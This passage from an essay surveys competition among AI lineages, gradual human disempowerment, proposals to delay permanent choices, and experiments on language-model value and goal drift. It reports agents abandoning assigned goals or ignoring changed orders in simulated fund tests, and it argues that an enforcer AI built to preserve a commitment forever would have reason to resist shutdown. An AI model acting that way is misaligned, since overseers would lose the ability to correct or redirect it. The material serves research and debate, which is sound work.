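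1. Some values help their holders compete. For example, those who value hard work may do better than those who value pleasure.
2. A sophisticated pleasure-seeker could see this coming, work just as hard, and enjoy the proceeds later.
3. But to enjoy them later, it has to make sure that its future self and its successors still want the same things. This costs effort, which a rival that doesn't mind what its successors want can save.

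Suppose a careful lineage of AI systems checks every successor. It grows by a factor of 1.9 in each generation, and all its descendants keep the original values. A reckless lineage skips the checks and doubles each time, but in every generation a tenth of the systems that still hold the original values lose them. After 50 generations, the reckless lineage is 13 times as large as the careful one, but only 0.5% of its members still hold the original values, so most of the world would belong to systems with values that nobody chose. The careful lineage outnumbers the reckless systems that kept the original values by 15 to 1.

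Carelessness therefore helps a lineage spread but doesn't help its values spread. The essay concludes that competition would favour an intermediate level of stability. It guesses that this level would be lower near unclaimed resources or new kinds of mind, where speed is an advantage, and higher where others have already claimed everything.

This pressure would threaten any plan in which a loyal AI system competes freely with every rival, transforms itself many times, and then hands what it has gained to humanity. But it would also work against a system that rigidly preserved its goal of making paperclips. The essay's author guesses that a future shaped by such competition would be about 10% as good as one that humans controlled, and suggests building AI systems whose flourishing people would value for its own sake.

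Much depends on how far the checks slow growth. If they slowed it by 1% a year, a reckless group that started at one millionth the size of the careful groups would catch up in 1,400 years, but at 0.01% it would take 140,000 years, and the careful groups might have claimed everything within reach by then. A single ruler could also ban reckless copying. The essay replies that the ruler's own departments and AI systems would still compete with one another, and that a ruler who suppressed all internal competition would risk decay.

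### Losses that an agreement could prevent

Competition can also produce a result that every competitor dislikes. Scott Alexander called such situations multipolar traps in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). When people compete for one thing, someone can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value. The others must then make the same sacrifice or fall behind, until everyone has made it and nobody is ahead. Moloch, an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice children, stands for this process. Alexander hoped for a "Gardener", a power that would pursue human values and protect them from competition.

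The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, argued that such traps are the easier part of the problem. He first set aside whether humans can compete as workers, because he thinks mature AI will do almost every job more efficiently. Human values might still compete, because they could direct the work of AI systems, much as parents' values direct the work of a guard they hire to protect their children. The remaining question is whether good values could compete if every side had equally capable AI.

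Suppose two powers are settling a region of space worth 100. If both travel slowly, each gets 50. If only one races, it claims the whole region but burns 40% of it as fuel, so it ends up with 60 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each claims half and has 30 left after fuel. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty that kept both powers slow would solve it. Carlsmith is optimistic about this kind of problem, because everyone wants it solved and better technology should help the parties make credible commitments.

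### Rivals that would refuse to agree

Carlsmith's harder case involves rivals he calls locusts, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximiser would sign a treaty against burning galaxies, because it needs them for paperclips. Locusts would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, so neither side could offer the other a better deal. A competitor with any other goal could match their speed only by destroying the resources it wanted to use.

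Strong defences would help less than they first seem to, because they only protect what someone already holds. Empty galaxies would go to whoever arrives first. If the locusts and the other settlers start from the same place, a 1% advantage in speed could let the locusts claim every new galaxy along the way.

Locusts are an extreme example, and Carlsmith lists several other ways in which good values might be at a disadvantage:

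- Their holders may refuse to lie, steal or kill when a rival would.
- The most competitive way to organise a society might involve suffering or tyranny, which good people would count as a loss in itself. A century of success for liberal economies tests only a few of the possible alternatives.
- They may have to protect frail human bodies.
- A rival that cares less about value drift can spend less on preventing it.
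- Some bad values may be easier to persuade people of.
- A rival that doesn't stop to reflect can act sooner, even if it makes mistakes by its own standards.

Caring about what happens to the world can be a weakness. A reader of Christiano's essay showed this with a game. Player A values its own victory at 3, a victory for B at 2, and mutual destruction at 0. Player B values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. A moves first. Each player in turn can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. If A passes, B will press the button, because a 60% chance of winning is better than a 50% chance. A foresees this, so passing is worth 1.2 to A, pressing the button is worth 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, even though the players have the same weapons, because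 it would rather see B win than risk destroying both.

Carlsmith admits that he is free to choose a rival against which good values do badly, whereas real competition might never produce a pure locust. He also notes that competitiveness depends on the environment, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. A world of locusts might not be worthless either, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and anything that intelligent may be conscious. He doubts that it would contain much kindness, because cooperation among the strong does little for the weak. Millidge, by contrast, sees competition among near-equals as a source of kindness.

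Carlsmith's remedy is to limit competition before such rivals become powerful. The limits could include a ban on creating minds with locust-like values, or enforceable limits on space settlement, reproduction, technology and military power. He finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. The controls could turn totalitarian or end all discovery. They might also fail, because selection would continue among the people and machines that enforced them. He still concludes that the best futures would probably need a lot of restraint on competition, or at least on competition from locusts.

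Hanson fears the enforcer more than the competition. A narrow ban might partly satisfy both of them, since an authority that only prevented locusts would have less control over everyone else's values. But locusts may develop gradually. A company that starts to pursue growth for its own sake is already slightly like one, and somebody would have to decide when it had gone too far.

### Institutions that stop needing people

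People could also lose their place in society without any rival setting out to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but also by being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

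In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI replaced most workers, people would have less to spend and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Each decision to hand more work to AI could make sense to the manager who made it, and each AI system could do exactly as its owner asked.

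Governments would also stop depending on citizens' taxes and on officials and soldiers who might disobey. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to a rentier state, which gets its income from oil or similar sources and so depends less on its people. AI police could also predict and stop protests. Culture would lose a safeguard too, because ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading an idea after it had stopped benefiting anyone.

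These systems might not correct one another. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could use their profits to lobby against such taxes. A constitution might therefore remain unchanged while the people it protected lost all means of enforcing it.

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might grow richer than they are today but lose nearly all their influence. In the absolute case, AI companies might outbid people for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities, which could plausibly end in human extinction. The paper proposes measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening democratic control, but acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment.

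*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar drift inside companies. Humans decide what they want, machines do the work, and a shrinking number of people check the results and take responsibility for them. Without shared systems for checking and strict liability for failures, the paper predicts a "Hollow Economy" in which measured output is enormous but humans have little control. It also identifies developments that could prevent this, such as training people through simulated practice once junior jobs disappear.

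### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. He argues that every feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account makes the problem worse. Yet societies have often resisted or redirected technologies. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a social singularity, before such AI arrives.

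This makes a smooth loss of human power less likely. But people might not win the conflict, and a frightened government might automate its police sooner. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of the objection, arguing that economic pressure would weaken political resistance. Resistance would probably work best early, while a strike could still stop production.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI systems act through companies with human owners, argues that humans can protect themselves through politics because they will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. But the claim in dispute is that votes have force partly because the state needs its citizens. Once it no longer needed them, elections would bind a government only if whoever controlled its machines still chose to obey the result.

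The comparison with oil states only partly supports the darkest scenario. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes that governments tax the use of AI before they lose their reasons to serve citizens, and it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. Their rulers share some of the oil money but allow little political choice, which looks more like relative than absolute disempowerment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This supports the case for acting early, although all these states still need people to run them.

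People may also be able to do without some kinds of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A patient can decide whether to have an operation without being able to perform it. As long as people can still reject the results, the share of decisions that AI makes is therefore, on its own, a poor measure of how much influence they have lost.

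### How long people would keep their leverage

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a model to examine the hope that humans and AI will keep cooperating because each needs the other. In a negotiation, each side can count only on what it would have if the talks failed. For humans, that could be less than they had before AI existed, so both sides could accept a peaceful deal that left humans worse off than they are today.

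In the model, if AI makes resources in human hands 20 times as productive, people need 5% of all resources to live as well as they did before. Suppose it takes 10% of all resources to keep human workers and institutions going. An AI system that doesn't care about people gains from giving up that share only if it would otherwise lose more than 10% of its productivity. Once it can work at 90% of full productivity without human workers and institutions, trade alone can no longer leave both sides better off than they would be apart.

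People could still threaten to do damage. If the AI system needed nothing from them, the threat could secure their old standard of living only if the damage would exceed 5% of what the system could produce. Growth alone would remove this leverage. Sabotage that destroyed 10 units of output would be a serious threat to a system that could produce 100, but a system that could produce 1,000 would lose only 1%.

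Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI system that no longer needed people would also have less reason to harm them. Supporting them might take few resources as well. If resources became a million times more productive in human hands, a millionth of those resources could maintain people's old standard of living. But the AI system might have found much better uses for that millionth.

In the model's simplest case, the AI system needs nothing from people and sets the terms alone. Let *κ* be what the system gets from each unit of resources and *s* be how productive the same unit is in human hands. To keep people as well off as before, the system must give their welfare a weight of at least *eκ*/(*s* + *eκ*) in its decisions, where *e* is about 2.72, and the rest to its own goals. If *κ* and *s* are equal, this minimum is 73%. If *κ* is 100 times as large as *s*, it is 99.6%. The figures depend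 on how one measures the two sides' welfare, but the required weight approaches 100% whenever *κ* keeps outgrowing *s*. Mohseni assumes that *κ* would do so if the system's goals were insatiable. An AI system whose wants levelled off could be generous while giving people's welfare much less weight.

Competition among AI systems could then wear this care away. In the model, if versions that keep more resources for themselves also spread faster, an aligned population lasts only while somebody reliably penalises those versions. Developers could retire them, for example, or customers could stop using them. Unless the penalties cancelled its advantage, a version that started as one in a million and grew 1% a week faster than the rest would make up half the population after about 27 years.

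## The view that permanent choices should be put off

Someone who fears both a permanent government and endless competition might try to hold off both for a while and decide the rest later. Several philosophers and AI researchers favour some version of this, in which humanity avoids irreversible choices until people understand much better what makes a future good.

People who want to put off permanent choices mainly cite the record of moral error. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes MacAskill's example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and deeply committed to ethics but still defended slavery. In *Book Excerpt // The Long Reflection* (2020), a passage from *The Precipice*, Ord sees a clear decline in persecution over the centuries but thinks grave injustices remain, including the treatment of billions of animals in the meat industry. If ancient Athens had been able to build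 a permanent order run by AI, slavery might still exist. People today probably hold some views that are just as bad, and they can't be sure which.

### Learning more and the cost of waiting

Suppose humanity must eventually choose between two permanent constitutions. The right one is worth 100 and the wrong one is worth nothing. If people today have a 60% chance of picking the right one, choosing now is worth 60. If reflection would raise that chance to 90%, waiting is worth 90 times the probability that humanity still has the choice at the end. Humanity could lose the choice if it goes extinct or if somebody seizes power and decides for everyone. Waiting is therefore better if the risk of losing the choice is below one third. If reflection would raise the chance only to 65%, the risk has to be below about 8%.

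| Length of the wait | Highest acceptable yearly risk if reflection raises the chance to 90% | Highest acceptable yearly risk if it raises the chance to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 3 | 1 in 13 |
| 100 years | 1 in 250 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 125,000 |
| A million years | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 12.5 million |

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6, or roughly 1 in 550 a year. At that rate, a century of reflection would be worthwhile only if people learned a lot from it, and humanity would have practically no chance of completing 10,000 years of it. He therefore wants to make the world much safer before any long reflection begins.

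MacAskill thinks losing 10,000 years matters little in itself, because civilisation might last for billions. But Stocker points out that about 500 generations would have to give up benefits for people further removed from them in time than people today are from the pyramid builders.

Waiting could also make people worse at thinking. The essay *the long reflection as the great stagnation* argues that people who misunderstand the world do badly in war, trade and engineering. Without growth, one person's gain would usually be another's loss, so people might use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share. In the example of the two constitutions, the chance of choosing correctly could then fall below 60%. The essay favors reflection alongside growth and space settlement. It acknowledges that MacAskill does not clearly want to stop growth, and its objection is much weaker against a pause that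 only restricts settlement.

### The long reflection

Ord's strategy has three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, meaning that the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It then spends a long time working out what it wants, which Ord calls the Long Reflection. Only then does it try to achieve its potential. In *long reflection is crazy bad idea*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes proposed lengths for the Long Reflection ranging from centuries to a million years.

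In MacAskill's version, perhaps ten billion people would debate what is valuable. Different societies could also try different ways of life, and migration between them would give some evidence of which worked best. Ord would have people reflect before each bold and potentially irreversible step until they are sufficiently confident in the broad shape of their aims. Humanity could therefore settle one question while leaving others open, but somebody would still have to judge when it was confident enough.

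Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) accuses MacAskill and the movement around him of acting as humanity's legislators without anyone's consent. A worldwide debate would partly answer this charge, because everyone could take part. But a much smaller group would probably have to start it and write its first rules.

### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers a more general idea, which he calls viatopia. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he defines it as a stage at which society is heading towards a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares it to the higher ground that lost travellers climb to before deciding where to go. A society in this state might be rich, safe from catastrophe and good at avoiding war, with many futures still open to it. The long reflection is one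 form viatopia could take.

Under MacAskill's precise definition, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society with a 50% chance of such an outcome and a 50% chance of extinction would just qualify, if extinction is worth nothing. A society that had already made an excellent constitution permanent would also qualify. On this definition, keeping options open is only a means to a good future, although MacAskill includes it among the conditions viatopia would probably need.

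He leaves open who would make the decisions, so viatopia could have a world parliament or thousands of independent communities. It also has no fixed length, and superintelligent AI might do so much thinking that reflection would take little calendar time. One reader suggested that society should never give a final answer and always aim to become better at choosing. That would protect society from a final mistake but rule out any good outcome that needs a permanent commitment, such as an unbreakable ban on torture.

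### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed having an AI system do the reflection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. An AI system with this information would predict that Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky's system would similarly predict what all of humanity would want if people knew more, could think faster, had become the people they hope to be, and had "grown up farther together".

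The system would act only where these predicted wishes strongly agreed. It would need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. A firm preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a vague one held by 60%. If the predictions were too chaotic, the system would stop.

Every living person would count in the prediction, but the programmers would choose how to make it. Yudkowsky would let them switch the system off before its final launch but not steer it towards results they liked. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. He saw a problem with this, because an American from 1800 shown the year 2000 might have rejected it out of horror at interracial marriage.

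The system's first task would be to find out what humanity wanted to replace it with. Yudkowsky expected people to take over by voting directly once they were wise enough. But he guessed that the system's successor might include a permanent bill of rights. He refused to write one himself because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

This leaves minorities dependent on the prediction. Yudkowsky called it a real possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to exclude the other 20%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, recommends using it only after a simpler AI system has dealt with the immediate dangers. It also warns against settling disagreements through bargaining in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the talks fail. If 1% of people wanted everyone else to suffer, the others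 might have to give them everything to avoid a 1% chance of hell.

### The lock-in paradox

All three plans have to prevent people from making permanent choices too early, and the safeguards must last as long as the reflection does. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, in which people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

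Stocker argues that the paradox appears even before the reflection starts. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, and people might want to enhance their own intelligence before they reflect. But the reflection was supposed to decide whether to create such a government or change human nature.

Protecting many independent communities doesn't avoid the problem. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, warns of "perpetual pluralism", in which many cultures last indefinitely but no process of reflection improves them. Liberal pluralists might accept that, but people who want to keep looking for something better could not.

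Making the protective rules hard but not impossible to amend may only delay permanent commitments. Suppose a world charter bans such commitments unless two thirds of voters agree to lift the ban. If each 25-year generation has a 1% chance of producing a two-thirds majority that wants to fix its values forever, the ban has only about a 2% chance of surviving 10,000 years. One such vote is enough, because later generations could not reverse the commitments it allowed.

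The charter could instead require the same majority in three successive generations. If each generation decided independently, the chance of losing the ban over 10,000 years would fall to about 0.04%. But if the first generation could design its children's preferences, the next two votes would be a formality and the chance would return to almost 98%.

Making the charter harder to amend creates the opposite danger, that a minority of just over a third could block every permanent choice, including good ones, and keep the reflection going forever. A lower threshold for well-understood choices might help, but somebody would have to decide which choices qualify.

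The details of a constitution matter more if AIs enforce it. Loyal AI enforcers would not desert or rebel, so the written amendment procedure would be the only way left to correct a badly written constitution. That procedure would have to work in a world nobody imagined when it was drafted. If every digital mind had a vote, someone could pass an amendment by making a billion copies of one supporter, but if none did, a small biological minority might rule everyone else indefinitely. Letting voters change the electorate would help only if existing voters were willing to share the vote.

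Yudkowsky suggests starting with arrangements that people can later undo. He preferred a system based on humanity as a whole to one that gave each person a separate AI system, because a collective could later choose to make everyone independent, while separate individuals could not redesign the whole arrangement together. He also reconsidered a rule that every change should reflect a compromise, because even removing the rule would have required a compromise.

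The amendable charter would therefore be only partly amendable if AI enforced it. The enforcers could follow voters' current decisions, with no separate loyalty to the founders' values, which would let voters change almost every law. But the enforcers would still have to obey the voting procedure. A faction that could switch off that obedience could take over, and the obedience would be permanent if nobody could switch it off.

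### Hanson's objection

Hanson doubts that the permanent part could stay so small. He argues in the post on Overcoming Bias that many small, local choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. He thinks preventing such changes for centuries would require a true world government, with far more control than is needed to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People who grew up under that government might see a static world of discussion as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

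The best reply is that the authority could forbid only a few especially dangerous acts, such as seizing other star systems or building an army that enforces one constitution forever, and let economies, religions and customs develop freely. Ord wants only the international rules needed to stop one or two countries from jeopardising humanity's future. Hanson himself accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

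Having no authority wouldn't keep values open either. A power with a decisive advantage could impose its own values, and Hanson expects competition to make values converge eventually. So his objection is strong against a worldwide pause of many centuries, but much weaker against a short list of bans. But if the bans leave culture free to change for 10,000 years, the people who finish the reflection may share few values with those who began it, and they may have lost interest in the question.

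Even a short list needs strong enforcement. Stocker points out that a group might gain so much by reaching the galaxy first that it would break the ban, and others who expected this would have reason to go even sooner. Reflecting faster would reduce the danger. He cites estimates that a planet-sized computer could do as much computation in a millionth of a second as all human brains have done in history.

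He doubts that this solves the problem. People would have to make dangerous choices before they could build such a computer, and more thinking might never produce agreement if some good ways of life are incompatible, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin believed. In that case, reflection could still help people correct factual mistakes and see what they would give up with each choice, but they would have to bargain over the rest.

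### Commitments that expire

MacAskill's practical proposals in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) are more modest than a 10,000-year pause. One is to delay large claims on resources in space. The Sun produces about a billion times the energy that reaches Earth, so a country with a brief technological lead could use that energy to outgrow all others without fighting them. Countries could agree now on limits that would take effect only when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. They could also make travel beyond the solar system depend on international agreement.

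Another proposal is to slow AI development during its fastest phase. A country with a secure lead could pause without falling behind, or rivals could agree to cap the number of chips or power stations they build each year. MacAskill expects software progress to be much harder to limit. He also warns that relying on a single leading country or project would increase the risk of autocracy.

He would make new global institutions explicitly temporary, so that they would end after, for example, 20 years unless the parties renewed them. He thinks this would be especially useful for rules about AI rights and space resources, since nobody yet knows what those rules should be. Thomas Jefferson proposed that every law should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Its members started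 negotiating definitive ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. However, Intelsat had no army, and an institution with one could refuse to disband.

A law's term could be measured in calendar time or in computation. If AI systems think 1,000 times as fast as people, 20 calendar years would be 20,000 years of thought for them. Suppose instead that a law expires once the world has done as much computation as it would in 20 years at today's rate. If computing power doubled every year, the law would expire in just under four years. A group could also shorten the term by running useless calculations or lengthen it by hiding its computers.

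The expiry date also has to bind those who benefit from the commitment. Jefferson wrote that enforcing a law beyond its term "is an act of force and not of right", but AI enforcers could supply that force. The parties could prevent this by designing the enforcers' hardware to stop working unless several independent bodies approved a renewal, much like the AI chips in Buterin's emergency plan. The commitment would then end if nobody acted. The parties would have to keep any one power from controlling all the approving bodies or building replacement hardware. They would also have to give the enforcers the goal of upholding the commitment only until its expiry date, because a system with the goal of preserving it forever would have a reason to resist shutdown.

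A fixed end date can undermine cooperation before the date arrives, because repeated dealings sustain cooperation only while each side expects more of them. If two powers know that a ban on claiming space resources will end after 20 years, each has reason to break it in the last year. Expecting this, each also has reason to break it the year before, and so on back to the first year. The powers could avoid this by agreeing in advance on what would happen if they failed to renew the ban, such as an equal division of the resources. Automatic extensions would be riskier, because a party that liked the old terms could stall talks on new ones forever.

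A rule that every commitment must expire brings back the lock-in paradox. If the rule never expires, it is a permanent commitment. If it must be renewed every 20 years and each renewal has a 99% chance of passing, the rule has a 61% chance of surviving for 1,000 years but less than a 1% chance of surviving for 10,000. Once it lapsed, a single generation could make its own laws permanent. The rule would have a 95% chance of surviving a century, which might be long enough for reflection if AI makes it as fast as MacAskill thinks it could.

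## Whether AI systems keep their values and cooperate

A permanent government, an AI-enforced treaty and a rule that protects a period of reflection all depend on AI systems keeping the goals their makers gave them. A lasting multipolar world also depends on AI agents continuing to cooperate when cheating would benefit them. Researchers have tested both behaviors in many experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, but nobody can test them over a thousand years.

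A language model's behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, so a model run from an exact copy of them in a century will have the same tendencies as it has today. The model's values can change when developers train it further, when it works from a long record of earlier events, or when a new version replaces it.

### Further training

Developers first train a model to predict a large amount of text. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and usually train it further to favor some answers over others. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured when the later stages set a model's values. At many points during training, they asked each of four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. They used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral.

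Fine-tuning had the largest effect. Training one Llama model on real chatbot conversations raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came in the first 9% of training. Training it on examples of general tasks raised its support for immigration by 15 points. Both datasets were meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular political views.

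Preference training on a popular dataset usually moved the model's answers by less than 20 points, though one method raised support for action on climate change by 27. The preferred and rejected answers in such datasets differ more in style than in values. When Bhatia and colleagues used pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one method shifted the model's support for immigration by 53 points, while another, which penalises any departure from the starting model, barely shifted it. A government that wanted loyal enforcers could use such a penalty, but the penalty would limit everything the enforcers could learn, not just changes in their values.

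Whether a model keeps its values also depends on what it is later trained on. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) trained a model to show compassion for animals, then fine-tuned it on either helpful answers or computer code. The helpful answers lowered its compassion scores to more than one standard deviation below those of a model that had never received the compassion training, while the code made no significant difference. The values may still have been present in the model but suppressed. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an earlier finding that further fine-tuning quickly erases what a model learned in fine-tuning, while what it learned from its original training text is far more robust.

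Some good behaviour has survived deliberate attempts to damage it. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a model that developers first rewarded for beneficial traits and then trained to give bad health advice. Its score on a health test fell by 0.30, but its scores on three broader tests of alignment fell by only 0.07 to 0.16. The comparison model had received no reward training at all, so the resistance might come from reward training in general rather than from rewarding beneficial traits in particular.

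Other results from 2026 suggest that the effects of alignment training can fade. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) cites one study in which later training for ability removed some of these effects, and another in which a small fraction of conflicting examples erased them. It concludes that nobody yet knows whether a model's trained character survives further reinforcement learning. Relying on an AI inspector that had to keep learning for centuries would require much stronger evidence that its values would last.

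### Long records and successors

An agent can also drift from its goal without further training, as its record of past events grows. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues asked agents to pursue a goal through records of more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). All the agents tended to drift further when the task was long and other people in the simulation pressed them to change course.

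*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models do better on the same test. Each agent ran an imaginary investment fund with orders to maximise profit, while messages urged it to buy shares in low-emission companies instead. The drift score was 0 if all the money was in profitable shares and 1 if it was all in low-emission ones. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or very near 0.

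The researchers then had each newer model take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had steered away from its original goal for 30 steps. The new manager could read the original orders and the whole record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further in the wrong direction. When they reasoned at length before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and GPT-5-mini did so only when explicitly ordered to reinvest the fund's existing holdings too.

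The plan to correct drift with fresh copies of a loyal mind may fail, because those copies would have to learn their work from the systems they replaced. Using several independent copies might not help if they all read the same record.

Some models had the opposite fault. In another test, the researchers changed an agent's orders from pursuing profit to keeping emissions low after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Voters who had just amended a constitution would not welcome such persistence, though the founders of a permanent one might.

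A population can end up with the wrong values even if few of its members' values drift. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes conversations between simulated people, each assigned values from an international survey. By a strict measure, only 1.9% of them drifted when GPT-4o played the parts, and 6.4% when Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, did. Yet many people assigned moderate values ended up with more traditional ones that put security first. The measure compared each person's first two conversations with their whole history, so it could not detect a distortion present from the start. A government that checked its AI officials only for changes in their values would miss the same kind of error.

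### New versions

Companies often replace a model while keeping its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 under the same name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Reversals also appear across longer series of model versions. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) compared the judgements of 106 models with and without a confident "right?" added to the question. The addition made GPT-3.5 Turbo agree 4 percentage points more often, but GPT-6.1 Sol 28 points less often. In five of the six model families, it increased agreement or had no effect in the oldest versions but reduced agreement in the newest. The cause could be greater ability, a change in training or something else. *Do LLMs Have Values?*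 (2026) reports that GPT models' values became more coherent from GPT-2 to GPT-5, but also that alignment training redirected models' values along the way.

These changes show that a series of AI systems can keep its name and its job while its behaviour changes greatly. A power that upgraded its enforcers would have to check their values after each upgrade. But companies alter their models on purpose, so the changes don't show that a model would drift if its owners wanted it to stay the same.

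### How alike different models are

If every country's AI systems came to think alike, one bad argument could mislead them all. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) presented evidence that different language models give very similar answers even to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, the models' answers to a request for a metaphor about time seemed to fall into two groups.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the data and found no such collapse into two groups. They also objected that the original study compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests, because any two answers about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about cooking. Some extra similarity remained after they corrected for this, but rewording the request reliably produced more varied answers. They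 left open whether the hivemind is real.

Models share some odd habits. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, and 27 picked "serendipity" at least once in four tries. It is less clear that models are becoming more alike. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found that newer models from six major companies gave slightly more conventional one-word answers, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and how unusual a model's answers were. Among models of similar size, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance.

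A shared favourite word is weak evidence of shared loyalties. Parikh also tested whether models hold a position under pressure. Whether a model held its position depended on its generation, and how it did so depended on the company that made it. The shared errors on questions of fact and law described earlier are a more serious worry for treaties and majority votes than any of these results.

### Feedback between people and models

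Models learn from people, who then learn from the models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could permanently entrench false beliefs. They call this entrenchment lock-in.

In one mathematical model, an AI system and a number of people all try to estimate the same quantity. Each person makes their own imperfect measurements and tells the AI system what they believe. The system combines these beliefs and announces the result, which each person treats as independent evidence. But the result already includes their own belief, so they count that belief twice and become too confident. The AI system then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on.

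Let *n* be the number of people, *a* how much the AI system trusts each person's belief compared with its own, and *b* how much each person trusts the AI system's belief compared with their own. If *n* × *a* × *b* is at most 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If the product is more than 1, the group becomes more and more certain of something false, no matter how many measurements its members make. With 100 people, values of *a* and *b* just above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

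The threshold may be harder to cross than it looks, because the AI system may give each person less weight as the group grows. If it gave each of the 100 people a weight of one hundredth, *n* × *a* would be 1, and the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI system more than themselves. People would also escape the loop if they understood that the system's announcements contained their own opinions.

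Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all running the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents began with differing opinions on a topic from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority" that had learned its opinion from them. On all four topics, opinions eventually gathered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9. The agents received no new evidence from outside, which might have moved their opinions back from the extreme.

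To study real people, the researchers used a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Over the whole year, however, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the most active users, all six measures of variety showed a negative effect, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

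The timing is suggestive because most other influences change gradually. But something else may have changed on the same dates, and a new version might change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they believe. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why variety fell. A year of messages can't show that any belief has become permanent.

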